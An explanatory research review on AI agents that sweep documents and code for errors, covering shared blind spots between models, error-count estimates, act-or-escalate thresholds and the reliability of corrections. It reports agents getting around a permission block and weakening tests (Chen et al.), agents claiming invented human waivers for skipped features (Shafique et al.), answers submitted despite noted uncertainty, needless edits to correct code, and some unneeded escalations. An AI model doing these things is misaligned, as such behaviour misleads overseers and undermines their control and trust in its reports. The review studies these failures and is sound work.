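### Do the author and the auditor share blind spots?

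Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

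When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The overestimate was sometimes especially large for models from the same company. Models may also prefer their own writing, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in a 2024 study (cited in Song 2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*). That is a separate problem, since a model could rate its own document too highly and still notice a wrong number in it.

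Other comparisons also found that different models tend to make the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Surprising outcomes explain some of that correlation, because they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On some of them, every model gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error.

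All of these models were answering questions, but an auditor looks for errors in an existing text and often has the contradicting evidence in front of it. Song tested auditing more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Three models from other companies reviewed them, and so did Claude, in a fresh session without the conversation that had produced them.

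On average, one Claude review found 27% of the planted errors, and one GPT-5.4 review with the same prompt found 40%. In the main comparison, a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, not because the models were different, since two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, almost as many as the mixed pair's 82.

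The mixed pair still missed 65 errors, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer found only two more. The benefit of using a different model seemed to depend on the material. On tutorials, every combination with an outside model scored higher than every combination with Claude alone, while on code the fresh Claude review scored highest. Asking Claude to check again in the same conversation was significantly worse than one review in a fresh session.

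Precision was about 30% for both Claude and GPT-5.4. This is probably too low, because Song counted any real error that Claude had made by accident as a false alarm. Some false alarms came from gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. About 7% of the outside models' false alarms were claims that a real tool or feature didn't exist, according to an automatic classification. A sweep agent whose training data are older than the software it checks could make the same mistake and delete correct documentation. The reviewers' severity labels didn't separate real errors from false alarms well. The outside models marked 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms.

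Song acknowledges the experiment's weaknesses. A program matched findings to planted errors, and nobody audited the matches. Some of the Claude records can't be traced to raw output. Claude found from 29 to 56 errors per run, and the main comparison uses one of the better combinations.

Calboreanu also tested whether models share blind spots, and the results were much more encouraging. He gave models from four companies a small artificial specification with five planted defects and ran each model three times. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five every time. Claude Opus 4.8 missed a mismatch between a producer and a consumer file in one run, and Grok 4.3 missed an outdated Jira reference in all three. No two models missed the same defect, so the panel as a whole found all five. False alarms were rare, and most pointed to real inconsistencies that he hadn't planted.

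Calboreanu presents this as direct evidence against shared blind spots, at least on this test. But the specification had only four files and 114 lines, and its defects were about six times as dense as the ones found in the real system. The models found 93% of the specification's defects on average, so they had few misses to share. A test for shared blind spots needs defects hard enough that several models miss some of them. Song's defects were hard enough, and 43% of them were missed by both Claude and GPT-5.4.

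### Estimating what a sweep missed

A team can estimate a sweep's recall by planting known errors in a copy of its documents and counting how many the sweep finds. Suppose it finds 15 of 20 planted errors, for an estimated recall of 75%, along with 60 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the documents contain about 60/0.75 = 80 real errors, and the sweep missed about 20.

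The estimate's accuracy depends on the quality of the planted errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 55 research papers containing 145 inserted errors. Evidence contradicting each error was kept in the paper so that a careful reader could find the error. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper. Newer models would probably do better.

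The differences between types of error were much larger. In ordinary reviews of the text without its figures, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims and 36% of the altered numbers. Qwen found 28% and 1%. Neither found any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the paper's tables show it rising. A team that planted mostly statistical errors would have overestimated both models. The planted errors should resemble those that people have found in the team's documents, including errors that span several files.

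An auditor can also give convincing evidence for a wrong verdict. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put errors into a table of information from published sources. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed every entry moved to the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers in support of the misplaced entries.

The auditor shouldn't know how many errors to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), disclosing the number in the prompt raised GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for matching the actual errors stayed at 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did match more of the actual errors when told the number, so the effect varies between models. A seeding test should therefore count an error as found only if the auditor identifies where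 it is and what is wrong, as Alharbi required.

Another method, capture-recapture, requires no planted errors. Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish migrated into a Danish fjord, according to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012). In a sweep, two auditors search the same documents separately, and the team compares their confirmed findings.

Suppose auditor A finds 40 errors, auditor B finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. B found 20 of A's 40 errors, or half. If B also finds half of all errors, its 30 findings imply a total of 60. The general formula is

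total = A's findings × B's findings / shared findings = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the auditors found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 remain unseen. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the counts the method needs: errors found only by A (here 20), only by B (10) and by both (20). The estimate is rough because these counts are small.

The calculation assumes that B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A found it. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose the documents contain 100 errors, 40 of which neither model can detect. Among the other 60, the auditors find 40 and 30, with 20 in common, as before. The formula still gives 60 errors in total and 10 unseen, but the true number unseen is 50. Even without complete blind spots, the estimate is too low if both auditors tend to find the same easy errors, because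 that increases the overlap.

In Song's main comparison, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 102 errors, 17 of them missed by both models. There were actually 150 planted errors, and 65 were missed by both.

The estimate can also be too high if the auditors specialise in different kinds of error, or if the team counts two differently worded findings of the same error as separate errors, because both reduce the overlap. But when two language models audit the same documents with the same instructions, an underestimate seems more likely, so it is safest to treat the result as a rough minimum.

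A person can avoid the models' blind spots by checking a random sample of the statements that the sweep did not flag. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the items that nobody reviews:

remaining error rate = base rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − share flagged)

In the example with 10,000 statements, the share of unflagged statements that are wrong is 1% × 0.2 / 0.9722, or about 0.21%. A person would have to read nearly 500 unflagged statements, on average, to find one error. If the person read 300 and found none, the team could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged statements were wrong, but that would still allow for almost 100 missed errors.

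## When should the agent correct, and when should it ask a person?

Whether a sweep agent should correct an error itself or ask a person depends on the probability p that the correction is right, the harm B from a wrong correction, and the burden H of having a person decide, including any delay. B and H must be in the same unit, such as minutes of staff time.

Assume for now that the person always decides correctly. Asking then costs H every time. Correcting costs nothing if the correction is right and B if it is wrong, so it costs (1 − p) × B on average. The agent should correct only if

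(1 − p) × B < H, or equivalently p > 1 − H/B

In this illustration, a person's decision costs 5 minutes.

| Cost of a wrong correction (B) | Example | Correct only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | A wrong date in an internal note | 0.75 |
| 100 minutes | A wrong step in a setup guide | 0.95 |
| 1,000 minutes | A wrong instruction for restoring a database | 0.995 |

The thresholds are higher than one might expect. If p is 0.90 and B is 100, nine out of ten corrections would be right, but the agent should still ask, because correcting would lose 10 minutes on average and asking takes 5.

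Chow derived this rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an unclear input. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply it to language-model agents and prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the agent's estimate of p is accurate. In a related field, learning to defer, researchers train a model together with its rule for sending cases to an expert. The system can then learn to send the cases where the expert does better, which are not always the ones where the model is least sure.

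### Fallible reviewers and findings that can wait

People also make mistakes. If the person decides correctly with probability q, the expected loss from asking is H + (1 − q) × B, and the threshold falls to q − H/B. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this formula for a small model that can hand its work to a larger one, but the algebra is the same for a person. With q = 0.97, the three thresholds in the table become 0.72, 0.92 and 0.965. The change matters most when B is large. At B = 1,000, the agent can act without asking if its chance of being wrong is at most 3.5%, instead of 0.5%, because the person would be wrong 3% of the time anyway.

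The relevant q is the person's accuracy on the findings the agent would escalate, which are probably harder than average. That accuracy also depends on what the person knows. Someone who sees only the same two files as the agent may make the same mistake, while someone who remembers why the team changed the timeout probably won't.

The agent can also leave a finding alone. If the finding is real with probability r, and an uncorrected error wastes D minutes, leaving it wastes r × D minutes on average. With r = 0.95 and D = 4, that is 3.8 minutes, less than the 5 minutes for asking. A risky correction would waste even more time, so the agent should leave the finding alone and record that decision. Otherwise, the next sweep will report the finding again. D can grow if other documents copy the error.

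In *Abstain and Validate* (2025), a model estimates the probability that an agent can repair a bug before the agent tries, and the system skips any bug below 0.5. Of 174 bugs reported by people, 27% had at least one successful repair in 20 attempts. Of the other 127, the system attempted about 21 (16.5%) and skipped the rest, so reviewers received no proposed fixes for the bugs it skipped.

Without such a filter, agents often change things that are already right. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The right response was to change nothing, but each model edited the correct code in 60 to 90% of its 50 runs. This is a harsh test because the models were given a reason to think something was wrong, but a sweep agent that receives a false finding from another agent is in the same position.

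The agent can also gather more evidence before deciding. In Shaikh's analysis, another look is worthwhile if it takes little enough effort and could change the decision. In the timeout example, the agent needs only seconds to read the pull request that lowered the limit, so it should do that before taking five minutes of a person's time.

### Three things that have to go right

A correction is right only if the finding is real, the agent has chosen the right side, and the edit is clean. In the timeout example, the code and the documents must describe the same timeout, 30 must be the intended value, and the agent must change both documents without damaging anything else. Suppose the probabilities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.97, each assuming that the earlier steps went well. Then

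p = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.83

This is enough when a wrong correction wastes 20 minutes, but not when it wastes 100 or 1,000. Even if the agent always chose the right side, p would rise only to 0.92. For p to reach 0.95, three equally reliable steps would each have to succeed 98.3% of the time.

The 0.95 probability that a finding is real is also optimistic. Only 63% of the functions that DocPrism flagged had a real error. Replacing 0.95 with 0.63 lowers p to 0.55, which is below all three thresholds. An agent that uses such a detector needs to verify each finding before considering a correction.

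Splitting p into parts also shows what to ask. If the agent is sure that the two numbers conflict and that it can edit the files cleanly, it only needs to ask a person which number is right.

### Where an estimate of p can come from

The easiest way to estimate p is to ask the model how confident it is. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for example, corrections it rates 90% likely to be right are right about 90% of the time. An overconfident agent in effect uses a lower threshold, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out. If it overstates p by 0.10 and the threshold is 0.95, it will make corrections whose real p is only 0.86. At B = 100, each of those corrections loses 14 minutes on average, when asking would have taken 5.

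Models are often far more overconfident than that. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent using the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% |
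| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

A team can adjust for this if it has past results. If corrections with a stated confidence of 90% were right only 60% of the time, a program can replace 90% with 60%. This recalibration removed almost all of GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error, but it couldn't help the model tell good solutions from bad ones. Across the three models, a random correct solution got a higher estimate than a random incorrect one only about 51 to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

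*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes the same problem with a different measure, the probabilities that a model assigns to each piece of text as it writes. Recalibration made the predictions much more accurate on average, but on one benchmark they were still at most about 2% better than predicting the average success rate for every program. A recalibrated score can be roughly right for a whole class of corrections, but the agent can't use it to pick out the safe ones. If the class average is below the threshold, the agent should ask about all of them.

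The wording of the question also affects the estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the share of failed solutions that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions almost equally, so recalibration could have achieved the same result. For the other two models, it may also have helped separate good solutions from bad ones, but the sample was too small to be sure.

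Another way to estimate p is to run the agent several times and see whether it makes the same correction. Mehta's results suggest that agreement is weak evidence that a correction is right. Four models each tried to fix 50 bugs, five times per bug. On 19 of the 50 bugs, GPT-5 submitted a wrong fix in all five runs. For almost every bug and every model, either all five runs succeeded or none did, so a model that misunderstood a bug once usually misunderstood it every time. Mehta also found that wrong fixes for the same bug resembled one another much more than fixes for different bugs did, but this is less convincing because two fixes for the same bug will usually touch the same code anyway. Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug before editing only raised its success rate from 44% to 46%.

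Agreement between models can be just as misleading. When Kaddour and colleagues asked the three models to predict their own success before starting, all three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Disagreement between runs or models is still a good reason to ask a person.

Deterministic tests are better evidence, but they often cover only part of p. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes agents that wrote code to carry out tasks in business software. A misspelled field name caused an error message, but a poor business decision usually didn't, and the agent almost always reported success. In one case, the agent invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in a fridge, and the code ran without an error. A link checker would likewise pass the setup guide whether it gave 30 or 60.

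The remaining source is the record for that class of correction, such as broken links or outdated version numbers. A person checks each correction, and the team counts how many were right. The team needs about 300 consecutive correct fixes to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because at a true error rate of 1% the probability of such a run is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The same calculation gives 11 fixes for a threshold of 0.75, 59 for 0.95 and 598 for 0.995. If one fix is wrong, the team needs about 470 fixes instead of 300 for the 1% error rate.

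At ten fixes a week, 300 would take more than half a year. The record is valid only if the team checked the fixes, since an unnoticed wrong correction would otherwise count as a success. The fixes should also be reasonably independent. If one script updates the same version number in 300 files, that is closer to one success than to 300. A new model or a substantial change to the instructions may make the old record unreliable, and a good record on broken links is not evidence that the agent can correct timeouts.

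### What changes the cost of a mistake

B includes both the harm a wrong correction does before anyone notices it and the effort of undoing it. Version history makes a wrong edit easy to undo, but a programmer may rely on a wrong timeout for months before anyone notices. Being able to undo an edit therefore lowers B most when people are likely to notice the mistake quickly.

Some actions can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a wrong notice to customers. If B is 10,000 minutes, the threshold is 0.9995, and a team would need about 6,000 consecutive correct fixes as evidence that the agent meets it. Few teams will ever have that many for one class of correction, so in practice the agent should ask a person before taking such actions.

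The threshold also depends on how many places the correction affects. Suppose a wrong correction in one file wastes 20 minutes, and the agent is about to make the same correction in 50 files. If it has misunderstood the problem, all 50 edits will be wrong, so B is about 1,000. A person can still settle the question with one answer, so H stays close to 5 and the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.995. An instruction file for coding agents calls for similar caution even though it is only one file, because the agents that read it may repeat its errors throughout the code.

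Other findings need a person's judgment even if the change would be easy to reverse. Suppose a company promises customers refunds within 14 days in one document and within 30 in another because it never settled on a policy. Neither number is right yet, so there is no p for the agent to estimate. Someone with the authority to set the policy has to choose. The agent can gather the two passages and explain the consequences of each, but it shouldn't choose one itself just because it seems more common.

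H can change as well. It is higher when reviewers have little time, because each question then delays others.

### Two written policies

Two projects from 2026 use written rules to decide which findings agents handle themselves. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026), agents translate formulas from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work, into Lean. Language models compare each translation with the original. Programs test the translation with sample numbers where possible and look for empty theorems, such as those with contradictory hypotheses.

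If a translation fails a check, an agent looks for the cause. It fixes simple problems, such as a wrong sign or a missing condition, and runs the checks again. Everything else goes on a list for human review. Auditor agents then review the list using the guidelines written for human reviewers. They make any simple fixes that remain. For harder cases, they add an analysis and suggestions for the person who will decide.

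Every edited translation has to pass the checks again, and only a person can approve one that fails. A person may need to do this when the reference work itself is wrong. The project found three misprints in it, which the library's committee has since confirmed.

On a test set of 471 statements from the project, the checks accepted 105, of which 5 were wrong (4.8%). When GPT-5.5 judged the statements alone, 15.7% of those it accepted were wrong. Most statements in the set were wrong, so with either method, a smaller share of accepted statements should be wrong in ordinary use. The stricter checks also flagged 45% of the correct statements. Mei and Douglas accept this because the auditors can handle many of the false alarms, which leaves less work for people.

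Programs that check the mathematics also seem less prone to false alarms than language models. In another dataset, the numerical check flagged 41 statements that the dataset labelled correct, and experts found a real defect in every one. The language-model checks flagged 50 such statements, of which 25 were false alarms.

The checks accept some wrong statements, so an agent that keeps editing until a statement passes could end up with a wrong one. Mei and Douglas therefore go too far when they argue that the auditors don't reduce reliability, because every edit goes through the checks again. They also don't measure how often the auditors' fixes were right, or how well the auditors separated simple problems from hard ones.

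Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, used a different policy. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from the programs' documentation. An auditor that had not written the code compared each finished program with the documentation and gave a verdict of ACCEPT, KICK BACK or ESCALATE. KICK BACK sent a missing or incorrect feature to another agent for repair, followed by another audit. ESCALATE sent a real ambiguity in the documentation to a person.

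The person could run the original program and see how it behaved, which the agents were not allowed to do. This is a good reason to escalate, because a person with better evidence is more likely to be right. A separate security audit graded its findings by severity, and low-severity findings alone didn't trigger another round.

The policy works only if the auditor recognises an ambiguity or a gap in its own understanding. An auditor checking the search program grep concluded that one option should reject negative numbers, although the manual defines a negative number as "unlimited". The auditor treated the existing behaviour as a defect, so another agent changed the working code and nobody asked a person. The change was reversed in the next audit, after the manual was reread.

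The auditors also missed a lot. In `less`, a text viewer, eleven options had no effect, but four rounds of audits didn't catch them, and neither did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. The program `make`, which builds other software, went through more than 20 rounds and passed all the tests the agents had written for it, but it could still build little beyond a simple program. The researchers then tried it on the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and fixing the problems they found took about another week.

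Agents also sometimes skipped a feature and claimed it had been waived, although no person had approved a waiver and the plan contained none. A sweep agent could invent a human decision in the same way. People's decisions should therefore go in a record that agents can read but not edit.

The finished programs crashed or hung less often on random input than the human-written versions, but the study doesn't show how much the audits contributed, because it has no comparison without them.

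Both policies could go wrong on the timeout example. Changing 60 to 30 in the documentation is a simple edit, so an auditor like the one in Mei and Douglas's project might make it without noticing that the choice between the two numbers is hard. Shafique and colleagues treat the documentation as the specification, so their auditor would probably send the code back for repair and another agent would raise the limit to 60, which would be a mistake if the team had lowered it on purpose. Under a safer policy, the auditor would ask a person whenever it is hard to tell whether the code or the documentation is right, even if the edit itself is simple.

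### Do language models ask at the right times?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether eight models can follow the cost rule when they have a good estimate of p. The models predicted, for example, whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model saw how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases, made its own prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

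All eight models escalated less as the accuracy rose, but they differed widely in how much accuracy they required. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at an accuracy of about 53%, and Llama 4 Maverick at about 92%. For two other models, the fitted trend stayed above 50% escalation even at perfect accuracy. Larger models from the same company were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones, so a team that changes models should test escalation behavior again.

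These thresholds aren't wrong in themselves, because the models hadn't been told how bad a wrong action was compared with an escalation. The researchers then told two of them that a wrong action was four times as bad, which makes the best threshold 75%. They also gave the models more time to reason.

| Model | Neither | Costs only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
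| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

The percentages are the share of decisions that matched the cost rule. Even with both kinds of help, GPT-5-mini got about one decision in eight wrong. Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost calculation brought it to almost 100%, including on a type of prediction that was not in its training. But when the researchers removed the information about accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it in otherwise correct arithmetic. At a cost ratio of four, only 48 to 68% of its decisions were right without that information. An ordinary program can do the arithmetic just as well, so most of the difficulty is in estimating p.

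These were small or older models that made yes-or-no predictions. In real work, an agent first has to notice that it needs help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. The researchers removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task by leaving out a value, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. The agent could ask for help at any time, and a language model acting as a knowledgeable colleague answered any question that targeted one of the gaps.

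| Model | Database: gaps resolved | Database: useful questions | Programming: gaps resolved | Programming: useful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

With all the information from the start, the models completed 86 to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for it, they completed 5 to 39%. On the programming tasks, completion fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. These drops exaggerate the problem somewhat, because missing a single gap was enough to fail a task. If an agent had a 60% chance of resolving each gap, independent of the others, it would resolve all four in a task only about 13% of the time. The low share of gaps resolved is still a serious weakness for a sweep agent, because an agent that doesn't notice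 a gap will guess.

The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 detected it more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of one category of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model with rewards for useful questions and penalties for irrelevant ones. It asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

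Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, looked more closely at agents that carry on despite having evidence that they need help. They took 102 repair tasks and introduced faults such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. Some faults cleared on a retry, but others needed outside help. When a fault needed outside help, agents across eight models had enough evidence to recognise the problem in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. The agents then made about 39 more tool calls, and in 34.0% of runs they continued until they reached the 80-step limit. In some runs, they tried to get around the restriction or weakened the tests.

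The agents could already stop and report that they had not verified their work. Adding a dedicated escalation tool, with instructions for when to use it, reduced the share of runs that reached the limit to 6.7%. Among runs with enough evidence, the share with an unsafe workaround after that point fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The tool also led to unnecessary escalations in ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, in which the agent handed over a task with no fix even though the fault would have cleared.

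Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only about 20% of runs that needed outside help. Chen and colleagues therefore gave this model an ordinary program that watched for telltale combinations of errors, such as a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the file's permissions. The program then prompted the agent to consider what it could still do and offered a partly completed request for help. On a separate set of tasks, the agent escalated 42.5% of blocked runs with the program, compared with 16.3% without it. After an escalation, a script removed the fault and let the agent continue, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. On tasks without a fault, the program made no detectable difference to the success rate.

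## How reliable are the corrections themselves?

A correction can fail to solve the problem. In the timeout example, an agent might correct the reference but leave 60 in the setup guide. A correction can also change something that was right, as when an agent raises the limit in the code to 60 although the team had lowered it on purpose. Or it can damage content unrelated to the finding, as when an agent puts 30 into both documents but drops a warning from the guide. A reviewer who rereads only the corrected sentence would miss the lost warning, and probably also the uncorrected guide.

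### Can a model correct its own mistakes?

Researchers first studied correction in a simpler setting, where a model answers a question and then revises its answer. They call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside feedback, such as test results, search results or a person's comments. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues also described it as unreliable, according to the literature review in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026). Other studies had reported improvements, but any improvement made with outside feedback doesn't show that a model can find its own mistakes.

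Later results were more mixed. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested models by planting mistakes in their reasoning. Every model recovered at least some of the time, including those not advertised as trained to do so. But the mistakes still lowered success rates by an average of 78.1% for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 41.7% for larger ones, excluding the reasoning model R1.

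Models seem to struggle with correction partly because they rarely question what they have just written. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most models corrected an error more readily when it appeared to come from outside than when it was in their own answer. On one set of mathematics problems, their responses to outside errors contained 179.5% more "correction markers", words that signal a change of mind, than their responses to their own errors. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the model's own error also made a correction more likely, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it.

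This is mildly encouraging for sweep agents, which read existing files in a new session, as if someone else had written them. In Song's experiment, Claude also found more planted errors in a fresh session than when it checked again in the same conversation. A stronger model may help less than expected, though. Li (2026), as summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, because the stronger models' errors were deeper. The stronger models may still end up with fewer errors, since they start with fewer.

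Revision without feedback can also spoil right answers. Take the earlier example of 10,000 statements, of which 100 are wrong, and suppose an agent revises all of them. If it fixes 80 of the wrong statements and spoils only 1% of the right ones, it removes 80 errors and adds 99. In general, a round of revision reduces the number of errors only if

share wrong × share of those fixed > share right × share of those spoiled

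Here the agent would have to spoil fewer than 0.8% of the correct statements to break even. Breaking even gets harder as the original documents get more accurate. A sweep agent should therefore change only statements for which it has specific evidence of an error, and it should check each correction against something other than its own judgment.

### Repairs that pass the tests

For code, the usual outside check is a test. The most informative tests for a repair fail before it and pass after it, because a test that already passed before the repair cannot show that anything improved. According to *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026), keeping only the repairs that pass such a test raises precision substantially. But the test may cover only one symptom of a bug, and an agent trying to pass it may repair only that symptom.

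In the timeout example, a team could write a test that compares the number in the guide with the number in the code. The test would fail now and pass after a correction, whichever number the agent changed.

Most of the evidence on incorrect repairs that pass their tests comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real problems in open-source projects and a repair counts as successful if it passes the project's tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier estimates. In a manual analysis of 251 repairs from an agent using GPT-4, 12.75% were incorrect but passed. In a study of three other systems, an average of 7.8% of the passing repairs were incorrect.

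Broader definitions give higher figures. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) summarises SWE-bench+, a 2024 study of successful repairs by the same GPT-4 agent. The study classified 31.1% of these repairs as suspicious because the tests were inadequate. For another 32.7%, the problem report or its comments already contained the solution. Excluding both groups reduced the agent's success rate from 12.5% to 4.0%.

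A more recent project, SWE-ABS, strengthened the benchmark's tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 repairs that had passed the old ones, or about 20%. Some of those rejections may be mistakes. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS researchers found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of one particular repair and would have rejected other valid repairs. They revised or removed those tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks and found the same fault in some of the benchmark's original tests, along with requirements that the problem description didn't mention.

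More testing can't completely settle whether a repair is right. *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that a test can refute a repair but can't prove it correct. If the refutations are valid, a score that counts every unrefuted repair as correct is therefore the highest score compatible with the evidence. In an extreme case, the text viewer in Shafique and colleagues' study passed almost all its tests although eleven options did nothing.

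These percentages come from different models, tests and definitions, so a team can't use any one of them as the failure rate of its own agent. They also cover only code with tests. Most statements in a document have no test, so a person checks the change by reading it.

### What acceptance by reviewers shows

A common measure of automatic repairs is the merge rate, the share of pull requests that people accept into the repository. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found a merge rate of 83.8% for pull requests written with an agent and 91.0% for human ones. The rate varies with the task and the agent. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that documentation had comparatively high merge rates across the agents. OpenAI's Codex averaged 83% across all types of task and 92% for documentation, while Copilot averaged 45% across all types.

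That may be encouraging for sweep agents, which make many changes to documentation, but it may also mean that reviewers read documentation less critically or find a wrong sentence harder to notice than a failed build. Merge rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) gives reason to suspect the less flattering one. It covers 1,105 closed pull requests in which agents tried to make programs faster.

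| Agent | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Codex, Claude Code, Jules | 73% each |
| Copilot | 50% |
| Cursor | 42% |
| Devin | 30% |
| All fixes | 57% |

Maintainers decided quickly whether to merge fixes, mostly without giving a reason. When the person who operated the agent also merged its work, the decision usually took minutes and left no record of a review. The researchers re-ran some of the rejected fixes, and most of the claimed improvements failed. An agent's own claim of success is therefore weak evidence, and apparently many maintainers had little other evidence. The re-runs don't show how many of the merged fixes had the same fault.

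Rejection is an equally poor measure of whether a fix was wrong. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes and found that the most common reason was that the fix was no longer relevant, for instance because another pull request had already solved the problem. Faulty implementation was the second most common reason. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that found that most rejections came from abandoned reviews, duplicates, and failed builds or tests, and that larger changes were merged less often. A sweep agent that runs every night could easily produce duplicates, because it will keep finding errors that someone is already fixing.

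Some tools propose a fix inside a pull request that a programmer is already working on. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025) reports that engineers at Bloomberg accepted 74.56% of the suggestions from one such tool, B-Assist. That figure comes from the tool's own deployment, where the suggestions went to the engineers who knew the code best. The study's researchers also sent open-source projects 57 unsolicited pull requests with improvements taken from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Maintainers had accepted 12 of these (21.1%), and others were still waiting for a decision. The fixes and the recipients both differed, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of either. Still, a team could probably raise the merge rate of its sweep agent's corrections by sending them to the people who maintain the files instead of to strangers, even if the corrections themselves stayed the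 same.

### Changes to things that were right

Like Mehta's agents, other coding agents have edited correct code after a report of a bug that no longer existed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 200 tasks in which people had verified that the code needed no change, and tested five models on it in four agent systems. Even leading models proposed undesirable changes in 35 to 65% of cases, not counting changes to tests and documentation.

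Gloaguen and colleagues then told the agents to reproduce the problem before changing anything. The agents made fewer unnecessary changes, but when someone had already fixed part of a problem, they now concluded that nothing was left to do. Similarly, if a person had corrected the timeout in the reference but not in the guide, a sweep agent that rechecked only the reference would close the finding too early. It should recheck every location the finding lists.

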